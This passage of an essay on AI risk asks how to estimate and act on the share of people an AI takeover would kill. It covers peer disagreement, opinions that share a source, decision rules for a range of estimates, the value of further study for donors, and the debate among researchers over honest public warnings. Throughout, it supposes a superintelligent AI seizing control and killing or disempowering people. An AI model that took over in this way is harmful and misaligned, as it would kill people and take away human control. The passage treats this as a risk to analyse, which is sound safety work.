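Pooling suits an outsider who has no view of their own. Someone who has studied the question and is confident of survival may ask why another person's opinion should change theirs. Philosophers call this the problem of peer disagreement, where peers are people equally well placed to get the answer right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the subject as very young compared with most topics it covers.

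On the equal weight view, each peer should give the other's opinion as much weight as their own. If two friends add up the same restaurant bill and get different totals, neither should assume that the other made the mistake. Likewise, if one peer puts lethality at 1 percent and the other at 50 percent, both should move to the average, 25.5 percent. If the chance of takeover is 10 percent, the first peer's estimate of expected deaths rises about 25-fold, from 8 million to 209 million, while the second's falls by about half, from 410 million to 209 million.

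On steadfast views, a person can sometimes reasonably keep their opinion, because if they have followed the evidence correctly, someone else's mistake doesn't make their reasoning worse. On intermediate views, whether they can keep it depends on how well justified they were to begin with. Someone could remain confident of survival on these views, but only by giving the peer almost no weight. Giving the peer's 50 percent a tenth of the weight raises a person's estimate of lethality from 1 percent to 5.9 percent. To stay below 2 percent, they would have to give it a weight of about one in fifty or less.

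Discounting a peer's view is easy to justify when a friend claims that each person's share of the bill is more than the whole bill. It is much harder when careful people have examined the same arguments and nobody has a track record. Saying that the peer reached the wrong answer isn't enough, since that is the point in dispute. A person confident of survival would need some other reason to discount the peer, such as an error that the peer could recognise.

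People seem to keep their own estimates when they disagree. After eight weeks of discussion, the Forecasting Research Institute's two groups were almost as far apart as when they began. If both groups had moved to the plain average of their final medians, they would have ended at about 10 percent, which is half the concerned group's figure and more than 80 times the sceptics'. The geometric mean would have been 1.7 percent. The choice of method changes the answer about sixfold because the sceptics' figure is so low.

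### Opinions that share a source

Counting how many people hold each view is misleading if many of them rely on the same argument. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Disagreement* (2018) notes that people don't always form their opinions independently, which makes it hard to say how much the number of people on each side should matter.

Suppose four people put lethality at 5 percent because they all accept the same guess that sparing people would delay an AI by only a month. Two others, with separate arguments, say 50 and 90 percent. The six estimates average 27 percent, but counting the four as one opinion raises the average to 48 percent.

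The right figure probably lies between the two. The four people's agreement is some evidence that the guess is sound if each of them checked it carefully, but hardly any if three of them just trusted the fourth. The estimates near a half deserve less weight for the same reason, and so do those of pessimists who all take their view from Yudkowsky and Soares.

Extra opinions may add little even when they aren't copies of earlier ones. Peng and colleagues found that a combination with learned weights matched or beat the strongest model in 11 of 16 groups using two forecasters, 12 using three, and 11 using four or five. Someone with time to consult a few more people about how lethal a takeover would be should therefore look for those who reason differently.

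### Acting without a single number

Some people think too little is known to justify a single number for lethality, so they prefer a range, such as 10 to 90 percent. *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes a similar attitude in betting. A person might bet on an event if the odds implied a 1 percent chance, bet against it if they implied 10 percent, and refuse all bets in between. This caution makes sense because anyone eager to take the other side may know more. Uncertainty about the physical world involves no such opponent, but an AI company that assures the public its system is safe may well know more than its audience.

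When the estimate is a range, a cautious rule is to prefer one option to another only if it is better at every point in the range. In the example above, AI safety spending saves a life for between $1,400 and $12,200. That is far below the $14.2 million that US agencies are willing to pay, so under this rule the spending is better than doing nothing. The rule doesn't rank AI safety against the charities, because each is better in part of the range.

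A rule that guards against the worst case always gives an answer. The rule is to choose the option whose highest expected death toll anywhere in the range is lowest. The table applies it to the choice between launching superintelligence now, with a 10 percent chance of takeover, and waiting a year.

| Lethality | Launch now | Wait, and takeover probability falls to 8% | Wait, and takeover probability stays at 10% |
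|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82 million | 128 million | 144 million |
| 90% | 738 million | 652 million | 800 million |

If waiting is sure to reduce the risk to 8 percent, its worst case is 652 million deaths. Launching now has a worst case of 738 million, so the rule favours waiting.

The main objection is that delay has a worst case too. Safety research might achieve nothing during the year, while 62 million people die who could have been saved by superintelligence. The worst case for waiting is then 800 million deaths, and the rule favours launching now. This holds even if useless research is very unlikely, because the rule doesn't account for how likely each case is. People can therefore get the answer they want by adding a bad enough possibility to the option they oppose.

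Another rule minimises regret, the most by which an option could turn out worse than the alternative. Launching now could result in up to 86 million more deaths than waiting, and waiting in up to 62 million more than launching, so this rule favours waiting. This rule depends less on outcomes that would be equally terrible under both options, but it also ignores probabilities. If the highest plausible lethality were 50 percent instead of 90, launching could result in at most 20 million more deaths than waiting, and the rule would favour launching.

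A range helps people check whether a decision depends on the disputed figure. If it does, they still have to judge which parts of the range are more likely, and averaging the values, weighted by likelihood, gives a single number again.

### Learning more before acting

A donor may do better to pay for evidence before choosing where to give. Suppose the donor has $10 million and thinks lethality is equally likely to be 10 or 90 percent. At the price in the earlier example, AI safety would save 820 lives if lethality is 10 percent and 7,380 if it is 90 percent, an average of 4,100. Charities that save a life for every $4,500 would save about 2,200. Without more information, the donor should choose AI safety.

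If a study could reveal the true lethality, the donor would fund the charities if it were 10 percent and AI safety if it were 90 percent. The average number of lives saved would rise to about 4,800. The donor could spend up to roughly $1.5 million of the budget on such a study and still expect to save as many lives as without it.

A less reliable study is worth much less. If it were right 80 percent of the time, a reassuring result would leave expected lethality at 26 percent, where the charities are only slightly better than AI safety. The study would then be worth about $110,000. Current experiments on AI systems justify moving expected lethality only to somewhere between about 40 and 60 percent. A study that moved it no further would be worth nothing for this decision, because the donor would choose AI safety either way.

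While funders wait for evidence, a takeover could happen or people could die for lack of better medicine. A large funder can avoid much of this loss by paying for the studies while starting the safety work that looks worthwhile at every plausible lethality.

### What to tell the public

Researchers who disagree about lethality must also decide what to say in public. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Carl Shulman accused Soares of deceptive rhetoric. He compared the claim that AI will almost certainly kill everyone to a climate campaigner falsely saying that missing the latest emissions target will soon kill 100 percent of humans. Climate change is dangerous even though that claim is false, and a campaigner who makes it misleads people about what they stand to lose.

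Soares defended his wording. He agreed that he shouldn't say "humanity will die" if he expected people to survive confined to the solar system, but he didn't expect that. He saw no need to mention stranger possibilities, such as revival by aliens, because most people believe in an afterlife and still warn their friends about lethal dangers without adding that death may not be the end.

That is a good answer about afterlives, but it doesn't address Shulman's main point, that an AI might well leave living people a small share of its resources. If Soares is nearly certain that this won't happen, he is being honest when he says that people will die, but someone who thinks it has a 50 percent chance of happening would not be honest in saying the same.

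Wei Dai defended the simplified message that an uncaring AI kills everyone as a possible "lie-to-children", because the full picture seemed to him too complicated to explain to most audiences. Christiano answered that a wrong message is bad for many reasons, even if it alarms people by a suitable amount. He doubted that anyone should tell such lies to adults, and thought people certainly shouldn't defend one after someone had challenged it in an argument.

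Dai then said he regretted the phrase. He had been trying to explain why he felt less of an urge than Christiano to correct Soares, and had not meant to recommend telling adults simplified falsehoods.

Christiano has the better argument about the message. A simplification chosen to change how much people worry also affects decisions its author never considered. Someone told that an AI takeover would certainly kill everyone will overestimate how many lives a safety project saves, and may accept too long a delay. They may also stop trusting the warning about takeover once they learn that many researchers put the chance of death near 50%.

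Dai's worry that a 50 percent chance of death sounds too reassuring is still reasonable. A speaker can address it honestly by saying that informed people disagree about whether a takeover would kill almost everyone or leave many alive, that a common estimate of the share killed is about half, and that survivors might live badly and would have no control over what the AI did next.
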